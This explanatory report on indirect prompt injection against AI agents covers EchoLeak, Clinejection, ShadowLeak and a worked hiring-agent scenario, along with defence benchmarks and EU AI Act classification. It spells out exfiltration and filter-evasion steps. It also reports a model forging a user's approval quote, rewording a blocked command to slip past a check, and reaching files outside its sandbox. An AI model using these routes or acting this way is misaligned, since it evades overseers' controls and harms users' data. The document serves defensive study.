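Even an agent that can only read may help an attacker by misleading its user. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a real email, analysed by the security company Barracuda, that contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary could still present it as legitimate or urgent.

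Hostile instructions can also reach an agent through logs. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a technical director at the security company Check Point describes a company whose agents read its security logs. Attackers wrote an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, and an agent stopped recording their activity. The story is hard to verify because it comes from a vendor and the company is unnamed. But the same route exists wherever an AI judge reads another agent's log. A judge that compares the invented hiring agent's scores with the original CVs also reads any instructions the applicants hid in them.

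An agent that browses the web can send data out as well as take hostile instructions in, because the web addresses it visits can contain data. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent look for sensitive information in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained that information. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the network records of the user's employer. OpenAI fixed the problem, and there is no evidence that anyone used the attack against real victims.

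If an agent has memory, an attack can affect later runs that contain no hostile documents. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model could copy an injection into its memory. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported four research attacks on agents within ten days, one of which used poisoned memory.

An agent that can execute code can turn text it reads into a running program. Salt Labs, a security research team, tested this on the Manus agent, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus detected an ordinary hidden instruction in an email and warned its owner. The researchers then disguised harmless code in an unusual notation. Manus ran the code while trying to decode it, and warned its owner only afterwards. Manus's developers have since fixed the flaw.

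An agent that both reads and sends email could spread an injection from one mailbox to the next, like a computer worm. Attackers can profit most directly from an agent with payment tools, but they can also use an agent without them to commit fraud. In one of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email made the AI include a fake urgent task in its summary, to change a supplier's bank details. An employee who trusted the summary would then have sent the money.

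Consumers already grant much of this access. TechRadar cites a report by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

Tools are another entry point because the harness puts their descriptions into the context. Many agents get tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through a shared protocol, or from "skills", which are packaged instructions for a type of task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions appeared in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills that the company flagged as suspicious. The shares among all MCP servers and skills would be much lower.

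### The combination that lets an attacker steal data

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads text from outsiders, has access to private data, and can send data out. An agent that reads strangers' emails without access to private data can be misled but has nothing to leak. If it also has private data but can't send anything out, the attacker receives nothing. If an agent has private data and an email account but reads only trusted text, the attacker can't get instructions to it.

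Approving tools one at a time can therefore miss the danger. Suppose a company lets an agent summarise incoming email in March, connects it to the customer database in April and adds web browsing in June. Each request sounds reasonable, but by June an email can lead the agent to look up customers and put their details into a web address. The overseer has to reassess the whole set of tools whenever the agent gets a new one.

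The three parts can also be spread across different agents. One may read an outsider's document, a second may have access to the database and a third may send messages. If they pass text to one another, the system has all three parts even though no single agent does.

To cause other kinds of harm, such as deleting files, changing a score or sending a payment, an attacker only needs to get text to an agent that can take those actions. Removing the hiring agent's access to private data would prevent theft, but an applicant could still get a better score by planting instructions.

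### One hidden instruction in a CV

The hiring agent has the full combination. It reads CVs and web pages written by strangers, it can open a database with the records of 500 people, and it can send information out by email, through the browser or in a calendar invitation. It can also send information out through the code interpreter if the interpreter has internet access.

Suppose applicant 340 submits a CV with white text on a white background. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV, but the harness extracts all the text and puts it in the agent's context, where it can influence every later step of the run.

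| Step | Possible effect | What makes it possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read the CV | The hidden instruction enters the context | The harness passes on text that people can't see |
| 2. Parse the CV | False qualifications enter the record, or the agent runs the attacker's code | The agent writes its own code and can run anything |
| 3. Look up public pages | The agent opens the attacker's page and receives longer instructions | The browser can open any address |
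| 4. Fetch the job requirements | The agent also fetches other applicants' records | The database login covers all 500 people |
| 5. Score the applicant | A high score that the CV doesn't support | The agent decides the score |
| 6–7. Book an interview | A better applicant loses the place | No one reviews ordinary invitations |
| 8. Send the email | Other applicants' data goes out with the invitation | The agent writes the text itself |

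The inflated score is the most likely outcome because it requires only the agent's normal permissions, and thousands of otherwise honest job-seekers would benefit from it. Barracuda describes a real CV with hidden text telling an AI screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10.

Data theft requires more privilege, but someone who wants the records can apply for the job under a false name. Restricting the email tool to addresses in the applicant database wouldn't stop this attacker, because their own address would be in it. The agent could still email them 499 people's details.

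Running each applicant separately limits the damage, since applicant 340's text never enters applicant 341's context. That protection disappears if the agent saves the instruction in a shared memory file, or if its database login lets it change other applicants' scores. An investigator should also read the text the harness extracted, because the recruiter could not tell from the CV on screen why the score was high.

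### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's documents. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw (CVE-2025-32711) that let an outsider make it leak those documents by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' own account.

The email's instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter let them through. Copilot searches for material relevant to each question, and the attack worked only if that search found the email. The researchers therefore repeated the instructions under many headings about everyday staff matters, such as onboarding and leave. When an employee asked about one of these topics, part of the email could enter Copilot's context alongside confidential material.

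**What Copilot was allowed to do.** It could read the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. It couldn't send an email, so the researchers had to find another way out:

1. They had Copilot put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address and include that address in its answer as a link. Copilot normally removed outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
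2. They replaced the link with an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee wouldn't have to click on anything.
3. The page accepted images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data on to the researchers' server.

The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't reveal where the image came from. Aim Labs accurately calls the attack "zero-click", but it still required someone to ask Copilot a question.

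Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. According to Ravia, customers couldn't have prevented the attack by changing any setting.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. The case is strong evidence that such theft was possible, but only researchers are known to have done it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database is 7.5.

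For an overseer, the most useful part of the case is how the data got out. It left through the software that displayed Copilot's answer, which few people would think of as one of the agent's tools. A list of Copilot's tools would have shown no way to send a message.

### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort the problem reports people post on GitHub, which hosts Cline's code. This setup created a weakness that probably led to an unauthorised release of Cline's software two months later.

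Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the harness inserted each report's title into the model's prompt. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, published the details in *Clinejection* under the username adnanthekhan. In a copy of the project, a crafted title led Claude to install a package of Khan's choosing in every attempt. The package could run code during installation, before the model could inspect it.

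**What the agent was allowed to do.** The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and edit problem reports but not change the software. However, it could also run any command on its temporary machine. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains that this machine shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that published new versions every night. An attacker could force the genuine files out of the cache, put altered ones in their place, and wait for the nightly job to load them. The attacker's code would then run in a job with access to the keys for publishing Cline.

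Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, without success. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan publishing the details on 9 February, and started replacing its keys. But it deleted the wrong key for npm, a public registry of software packages, so the exposed one kept working.

On 17 February someone used that key to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool with an extra script that installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours before Cline released a clean one and revoked the right key.

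Rizwan says the package contained no malicious code and that nobody took users' data. The intruder could have released something much worse with the same key but chose not to. Cline's extensions for code editors, which have millions of installations, were unaffected because the company had replaced their keys correctly.

The intruder probably got the key through prompt injection. Khan found signs of cache tampering between 31 January and 3 February, and called the problem-report agent the most obvious way in. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the attacker had found Khan's test in public before the details came out, and used the injection to steal the keys.

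Cline's developers had limited what the agent could do on GitHub but overlooked what other software would later read from the same cache. An employer could make the same mistake with the hiring agent. If payroll software imports the agent's parsed CVs when someone is hired, text from a stranger can reach that software even though the agent has no access to it.

### How common attacks are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest detailed count of injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for thousands of phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other sources raised the total to 15,387. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

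| Apparent purpose | Injections |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupting the AI's output, for example with random text | 8,894 |
| Keeping AI from reusing content or personal details | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a person, product or source | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Some injections had more than one purpose. Many came from site owners who didn't want AI systems using their pages, so these were not really attacks in the usual sense. Of the promotional injections, 48 recommended a job candidate to screening software. In tests, most models ignored most of the injections, but small models followed up to 8% of them when given a page as plain text.

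Google looked for a trend in the same public archive, which holds two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and had people check the results. The number of matches in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's April report gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very low base.

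Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025, but expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

The security company Forcepoint took a more alarming view that month in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten injections on live websites. One contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, another a command to delete files, and a third a request for a secret key. Others would only have made the AI write a poem about corn or repeat the word "cows". Sewani says every case ends in a real-world action, but the examples show only text on web pages, not an agent obeying it.

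Google is probably right that attacks on the public web were unsophisticated, but its scan is much weaker evidence about attacks elsewhere. The scan didn't cover email or most social media. It also relied on well-known phrases, so it would probably have missed an email like EchoLeak's, which was written to look like ordinary business. The Cline break-in happened in February 2026, the last month of Google's comparison.

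Later reports suggest that criminals have become more serious. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents. The October email that Barracuda reported was also well made. It came from a public-sector domain, looked like internal correspondence and had a trusted spam score, but Barracuda didn't say how many people received it.

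The largest recent attacks on software developers came from two self-spreading programs that hit package registries in May and June 2026. The first compromised more than 170 packages. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, both programs exploited configuration files for AI coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor. An attacker can use such files to make an assistant run malicious code without persuading the model, so these attacks don't necessarily count as prompt injection.

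Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and it measures the number of attempts far better than the number of victims. The public figures are also a poor guide to one employer's risk. Khodayari and colleagues could count 48 job-candidate injections because they were on public web pages, but most CVs go straight to an employer and never appear in a web archive.

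## Testing for prompt injection and limiting the damage

To test whether an agent would follow hostile instructions, a tester plants some where the agent will read them and measures how often it follows them, which is called the attack success rate. This rate can't be inferred from the number of hostile instructions on the web. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets, which tools the agent has and which safeguards are on, so a rate without those details is hard to interpret.

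Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* describes how the security company builds a prompt injection test. The company simulates workplaces, including one that has an HR tool with a database, and puts placeholders where outsiders' text would normally appear, such as the body of an email or a line on a bill. When the agent reads a placeholder, the attacker can replace it with an injection that stays in place for later steps. Checking the simulated database and mailbox is the safest way to score the test, since an agent may carry out the attacker's instruction without mentioning it.

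### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If one attempt succeeds with probability q, and k attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose the hypothetical hiring agent follows the instructions in a hostile CV 1% of the time, and 20 of the 500 applicants submit one. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

| Success rate of one attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts |
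| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attempt to attack Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was controlling a computer through its screen without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% at the eighth attempt. In the test, it reached 78.6% only at the 200th, probably because the 17.8% was an average over some situations where the attack succeeded quickly and others where it never did.

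An average failure rate of 1% can therefore mean that an agent fails once in 100 attempts in every situation, or that it fails every time in one situation out of 100. The difference matters to an employer with a single hiring agent, because its set-up might be the one that always fails.

The formula can also be too optimistic. One person who applies 20 times under different names, and rewrites the text after each rejection, has a better chance on the last attempt than on the first. But if 20 applicants copy the same hidden sentence from a website, their CVs count as little more than one attempt.

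### Why fixed tests make defences look better than they are

The best-known early test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has 97 tasks in simulated workplaces, such as a bank and a travel agency, and 629 test cases that each pair a task with an attack. The models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even when nobody attacked them. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a detector reduced this to 8%. These figures are now out of date, but researchers still use the tasks to compare defences.

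A defence that blocks most of a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who tries something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get round a model's rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used automated search and human experts to adapt their attacks to each defence, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

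Attackers may not need access to their target to prepare an attack. In *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), Andy Zou of the security company Gray Swan reports that 15% to 50% of the attacks from the company's public contests also worked on other models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a later contest with 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Some of these attacks also worked on other models, so an attacker could develop a hostile CV on one model and send it to an employer that uses another.

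The clearest recent evidence on adaptive attackers comes from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1, published by the start of September 2026. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. Both versions' training had included these scenarios. "Probes" in the table are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

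| Model, with thinking on | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

These percentages are shares of attempts. With probes on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios, which matters more than the 18.21% when an attacker needs only one success.

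Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, because real attackers don't know the exact scenario and risk detection if they keep trying. This is a fair point about an agent built in-house, but a weaker one about a hiring product on general sale, because an attacker could buy the product and rehearse. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% shows that the lower figure depended largely on the weakness of the attacker, though the higher figure is not a forecast for ordinary use.

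Models' rankings can also change when attackers adapt over a conversation. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), adapting raised attackers' success rate against GPT-5.4 from the low single digits to nearly 25%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts but had the lowest rate of all 15 models, about 8%, against adaptive attackers. Cisco's attackers typed their requests directly, so these figures don't apply to hidden text in a CV. But a buyer who compares models only by single-attempt injection scores could easily choose one that does worse against adaptive attackers.

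### Results from the second half of 2026

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of indirect injections, built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. The edition used in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had succeeded against several models. The table lists the benchmark's main results alongside those from Anthropic's other tests and Gray Swan's public tracker of December 2026. The tracker results come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

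| Test and model | Attempts allowed | Tools | Safeguards against injection | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | Coding, other tools, screen control | None | 1.0% |
| Benchmark, Claude Opus 5 | 15 | Same | None | 4.8% |
| Benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | Same | Any in the public service | 9.2% |
| Shade, Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Screen control | None; probes | 0.07% of attempts; 0.07% |
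| Browser test, Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Browser | None; probes and a check on actions | 2.64% of attempts; 0% |
| Tracker, Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | Not reported | Not reported | 2.3% |
| Tracker, Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | Not reported | Not reported | 94.3% |

The benchmark and tracker figures are the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. In the tracker, Anthropic's models came close behind Gemini's. Models with freely downloadable weights generally did worse, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds the tracker itself and controls what it publishes. It also does paid work for AI developers, but it releases the underlying results so others can check them.

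Two figures reported under the same benchmark name aren't necessarily comparable. Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 reported 2.0% for the model within 15 attempts, less than half the later 4.8%. But the July edition of the benchmark had only 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the later test included a safeguard that passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when they look like hacking.

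That safeguard, a filter against a different danger, unexpectedly increased exposure to prompt injection in the coding tests. With the earlier Shade attacker, the older model answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An employer should test the whole product it will use, including any model that can take over, and test it again when the supplier changes a part.

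The risk also depends on which tools the agent uses. Within 15 attempts on the benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it controlled a screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called other tools directly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, was still less resistant than larger Claude models on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it controlled a screen. The hiring agent should probably read CVs as files and use the calendar through its programming interface, even if a version that clicks through ordinary websites would be quicker to set up.

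The 0% result in the browser test has two limitations. Testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on Fable 5.1 without adapting them. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, a result of zero would be consistent with up to 2.7% of real situations being vulnerable.

Other testers get much worse results. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models on 147 hostile scenarios from company work in seven industries, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for a company that sells AI security, and tests define failure differently. Still, the gap between "most scenarios" and 1% is a good reason for an employer to run its own test, using its own documents and definition of harm.

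Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) describes the model's prompt injection results as similar to or better than those of Opus 5.

### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

Developers train models on tasks that contain injections and reward them for continuing with the user's task. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a web page or an email.

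Resistance to prompt injection has improved a lot between model generations. In Anthropic's July browser test, without any safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. Training on injections probably explains much of the difference, but the models also differ in other ways, and the test didn't separate the causes.

These tests measure successful attacks, not the legitimate work a more suspicious model might fail to do. Some embedded instructions are harmless and useful. A hiring manager may write in an email, "skip candidates who have already interviewed with us", and an agent that ignores every instruction in an email would ignore it. An employer can measure how much legitimate work is lost by running the same ordinary tasks on the old and new models.

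The remaining risk comes from kinds of attack that the training didn't cover. Opus 5 held up well against the first version of Shade but very badly against the second, although the model hadn't changed.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that looks for attacks. Anthropic's probes scan what a tool returns before the main model acts on it. A second classifier then checks the action the model proposes, so an attack has to get past both. The second check can catch a harmful action even when the text that caused it looked innocent.

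The measured benefit varies widely. Against the stronger Shade attacker, probes cut the attack success rate by four fifths for Opus 5 but by only about a fifth for Sonnet 5. In the screen-control test, they did not change the rate for Fable 5.1. In an older browser test that allowed 100 attempts per scenario, Anthropic found that improved safeguards reduced the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

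False alarms are the main drawback of detectors. In AgentDojo, adding a detector reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from about 69% to about 41%, because it blocked so much harmless text. Detectors have improved since 2024, and even a fairly sensitive one could work for the hiring agent. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 480 honest CVs, a recruiter would have about five to read by hand. The same rate would be far more disruptive for an agent that reads thousands of tool results a day, because each false alarm can stop its work.

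As with trained models, an attacker can also search for wording that gets past a detector. The EchoLeak email got through by reading like ordinary instructions to an employee.

Marking untrusted text is a related measure that takes fewer resources. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses a method called spotlighting to set outside text apart so that the model can recognise it. The marking only helps if the model treats the marked text as untrusted.

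### Separating the plan from the data

Training and detection are meant to make an agent less likely to obey an attacker. Another approach is to build the system so that untrusted text can't determine which actions the agent takes.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models. For the hiring agent it would work roughly like this:

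1. The planning model receives only the recruiter's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program: read the CV, extract the work history, compare it with the requirements, record a score.
2. A second model reads the CV and extracts the work history. It has no tools, so an instruction in the CV can affect only the values it returns.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source.
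4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules. A rule might forbid any email that contains data from one applicant's file and goes to another applicant.

Text in the CV can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program without seeing the CV. This protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording the text, even with a thousand attempts.

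CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for a similar system without any defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The drop in completed tasks comes mainly from those where the plan depends on what the agent reads, such as "Do whatever this email asks".

The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, which somebody has to write and maintain. It covers actions and the movement of data, but not whether the data is true. If hidden text causes the second model to return "12 years as a nurse", the program still runs as planned, but with a false number. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has developed a similar design, FIDES, which tracks where information came from and blocks forbidden flows.

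### Forbidding dangerous combinations

In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta proposes a simpler rule. Without supervision, an agent should have at most two of these powers in one session:

- It processes text from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It changes things outside itself or communicates with outsiders.

If a task needs all of these powers, a person should approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check should be in place. The rule is easy to apply during a design review and needs no special software. It also covers more than data theft, because the last power includes changing records as well as sending information.

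Meta's rule is a design principle and has no success rate to report. Its drawback is that many useful agents break it. The hiring agent has all three powers, so the employer would have to split it up or add approvals.

A permitted pair can still do harm. For example, an agent without private data can inflate a stranger's score. The rule also applies only "in one session", so a note saved from a hostile page could be read in a later session that has private data.

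### Permissions that the model can't change

Access control can limit the damage from an attack that goes undetected. If the harness gives the run for applicant 340 a database key that opens only applicant 340's record, a request for any of the other 499 records fails, whatever instructions the CV contains.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes prompt injection as a way of borrowing authority. The stranger who wrote the CV has no right to read the applicant database, but the agent does, and the hidden text gets the agent to use that right on the stranger's behalf. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The paper therefore argues that software outside the model should allow or block each tool call separately, taking into account whose authority the agent is using and where the content behind the request came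 from.

The check has to be outside the agent's reach as well as outside its prompt. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write code could write its own function for sending email and so bypass the checks in the email tool. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Fable 5.1 found that the model got around checks in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, with no attacker involved. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. An approval should therefore reach the harness directly from the user's screen, not as text passed on by the agent. In another case, a faulty security check was blocking the model's commands, and the model reworded one so that the check wouldn't recognise it. Anthropic's separate action classifier blocked the reworded command.

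How much protection permissions give depends on what they allow, so there is no general figure. In one of the few measurements, a file-tracking monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested prevented most of one agent's unsafe effects. But an agent can't complete a task if nobody foresaw the permission it would need, and staff have to deal with the refusals.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified limits on accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems. An agent may have permission to read any single record for a good reason and still end up with the whole database after 500 permitted reads. Capping the number of records per run would help with the hiring agent, which needs only one each time. Choosing a cap is much harder for an agent that answers varied questions about customers.

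### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. In the hiring agent, the code interpreter that parses CVs could run in a sandbox with a single CV, no internet connection and no passwords. If instructions in a CV led the agent to run hostile code, that code would then affect only the sandbox, which the harness deletes after the run.

A sandbox limits what a successful attack can do but doesn't lower the attack success rate, so tests that count obeyed instructions don't measure its benefit. It interferes little with tasks that need nothing from outside. But a coding agent that has to download packages needs exceptions, and an attacker could use any of them to reach outside the sandbox.

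Connections that look harmless are the most concerning. In an outside test, Fable 5.1 worked in a sandbox but could submit code to a compiler outside it, and in isolated cases it used this route to read files beyond the sandbox. The testers then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same route. Cline's shared cache was a similar oversight. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has released an open-source sandbox that security teams can inspect, which should help them find such gaps before attackers do.

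### Better models or guaranteed limits

Researchers and developers disagree about how far to rely on the model to resist prompt injection. Optimists point out that attacks are succeeding less often. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes the zero successes in Anthropic's July browser test as a sign that the problem may be over for browser agents. Optimists can also point out that companies let employees read email even though employees fall for fraudulent messages. If a risk is small enough, a company can insure against it, monitor it and correct it.

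Others argue for limits that hold even when the model fails. Willison (2026), writing in June about a challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed, accepts that training makes attacks much harder but still advises against running a live system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, which would benefit from a solution, said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be solved.

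Much of the dispute is about whether an average describes the risk. The comparison with careless employees is less reassuring than it sounds, because employees make mistakes independently of one another, while every copy of a model has the same weakness. Once somebody finds wording that works, they can send it to every company that uses the model, and the success rate for that wording may be close to 100%. Such a discovery would look like the jump in the Shade results.

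System design can guarantee only what a rule can express. Software can ensure that no applicant's data reaches another applicant, but not that a CV gets the score it deserves, because making that judgement is the reason for using a model. The case for limits outside the model is therefore strong for theft and irreversible actions, and in many systems such limits are easy to add. A better model may be the best protection available against errors of judgement.

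### A hiring agent whose reader can't send email

The employer can apply this by dividing the hiring agent into parts with different powers. Splitting a chain of steps among agents usually adds handovers for little benefit, but here only one part has to be an AI model, and the handover is a short form that ordinary code can check.

| Part | What it reads | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader (AI model) | One CV | Fill in a fixed form; it has no tools |
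| Scorer (ordinary code) | The form and the approved job requirements | Record a score for that applicant |
| Scheduler (ordinary code) | Scores and free interview times | Propose a status and hold an interview time |
| Mailer (ordinary code) | The final status and the address on file | Send one of two fixed letters |

The form provides most of the protection. "Months of nursing experience" accepts a whole number from 0 to 720, "registered nurse" accepts yes or no, and every answer must include the supporting line from the CV. An instruction to email the database to a stranger doesn't fit in any field. Even if it did, the reader has no access to the database, and the mailer can't write its own text.

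If the reader could add a free-text "summary" and another model scored the applicant from it, instructions hidden in the CV could still reach the second model through the summary. The recruiter's screen should also show the quoted lines of the CV as plain text and load no links or images, because in EchoLeak the data leaked through the software that displayed the answer.

The employer loses some useful abilities. The agent can look up public pages about applicants only through a second reader with an equally strict form. It can't write a personal letter or respond to "I can only come after four o'clock". Most importantly, the form doesn't fit unusual careers well. A military medic who retrained, or someone who explains a gap in a covering letter, may have relevant experience that fits none of the fields. The reader needs an "unclear" option that sends the CV to a recruiter, but if it chooses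 that option for many applicants, the employer saves much less time.

The remaining attack is to manipulate the score. Hidden text can still cause the reader to enter 144 months instead of 14, and 144 is a valid number. The employer can make this harder by comparing the text the harness extracts with what is visible on the page, and by having code check that the dates in the quoted lines add up to the number entered. Neither check stops an applicant from lying about dates in visible text, which employers have always had to catch through interviews and references.

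If each of 20 hostile CVs still has a 1% chance of succeeding, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. One success could have exposed the records of 499 other people in the original design, whereas in the new design it gets somebody an interview that another applicant should have had.

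## Deciding whether the AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The EU AI Act will require approvals, logs and several other measures from the earlier sections for agents it classes as high-risk, the category with the strictest rules short of a ban. The classification depends on what the agent is for, and how independently it works makes almost no difference.

### Why the Act covers agents without defining them

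The AI Act doesn't define "agent", but the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk says the Act's definitions of "general-purpose AI model" and "AI system" cover agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, and the model and its interface together make up an AI system. The rules for both therefore apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and its AI Office may still develop strategies for the risks agents pose.

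The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so it covers both an assistant that asks before every action and a coding agent that works alone for two days. The Commission can also consider the underlying model's autonomy and use of tools when it decides whether the model poses a "systemic risk". A systemic-risk finding gives the model's developer extra duties, but it doesn't make every agent built on the model high-risk.

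Whether the agent itself is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system in a professional capacity.

The most detailed guide to the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July. In September, the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described them as a draft, and there has been no sign of a final version since. *EU AI Act High-Risk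 Classification 2026*, a post by the compliance company Secure Privacy, says the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year. The company also expects regulators to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that disagrees with that reading should write down its reasons.

### Agents in regulated products

Article 6(1) covers products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices. It makes an agent high-risk if the agent is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product has to pass an assessment by an independent body.

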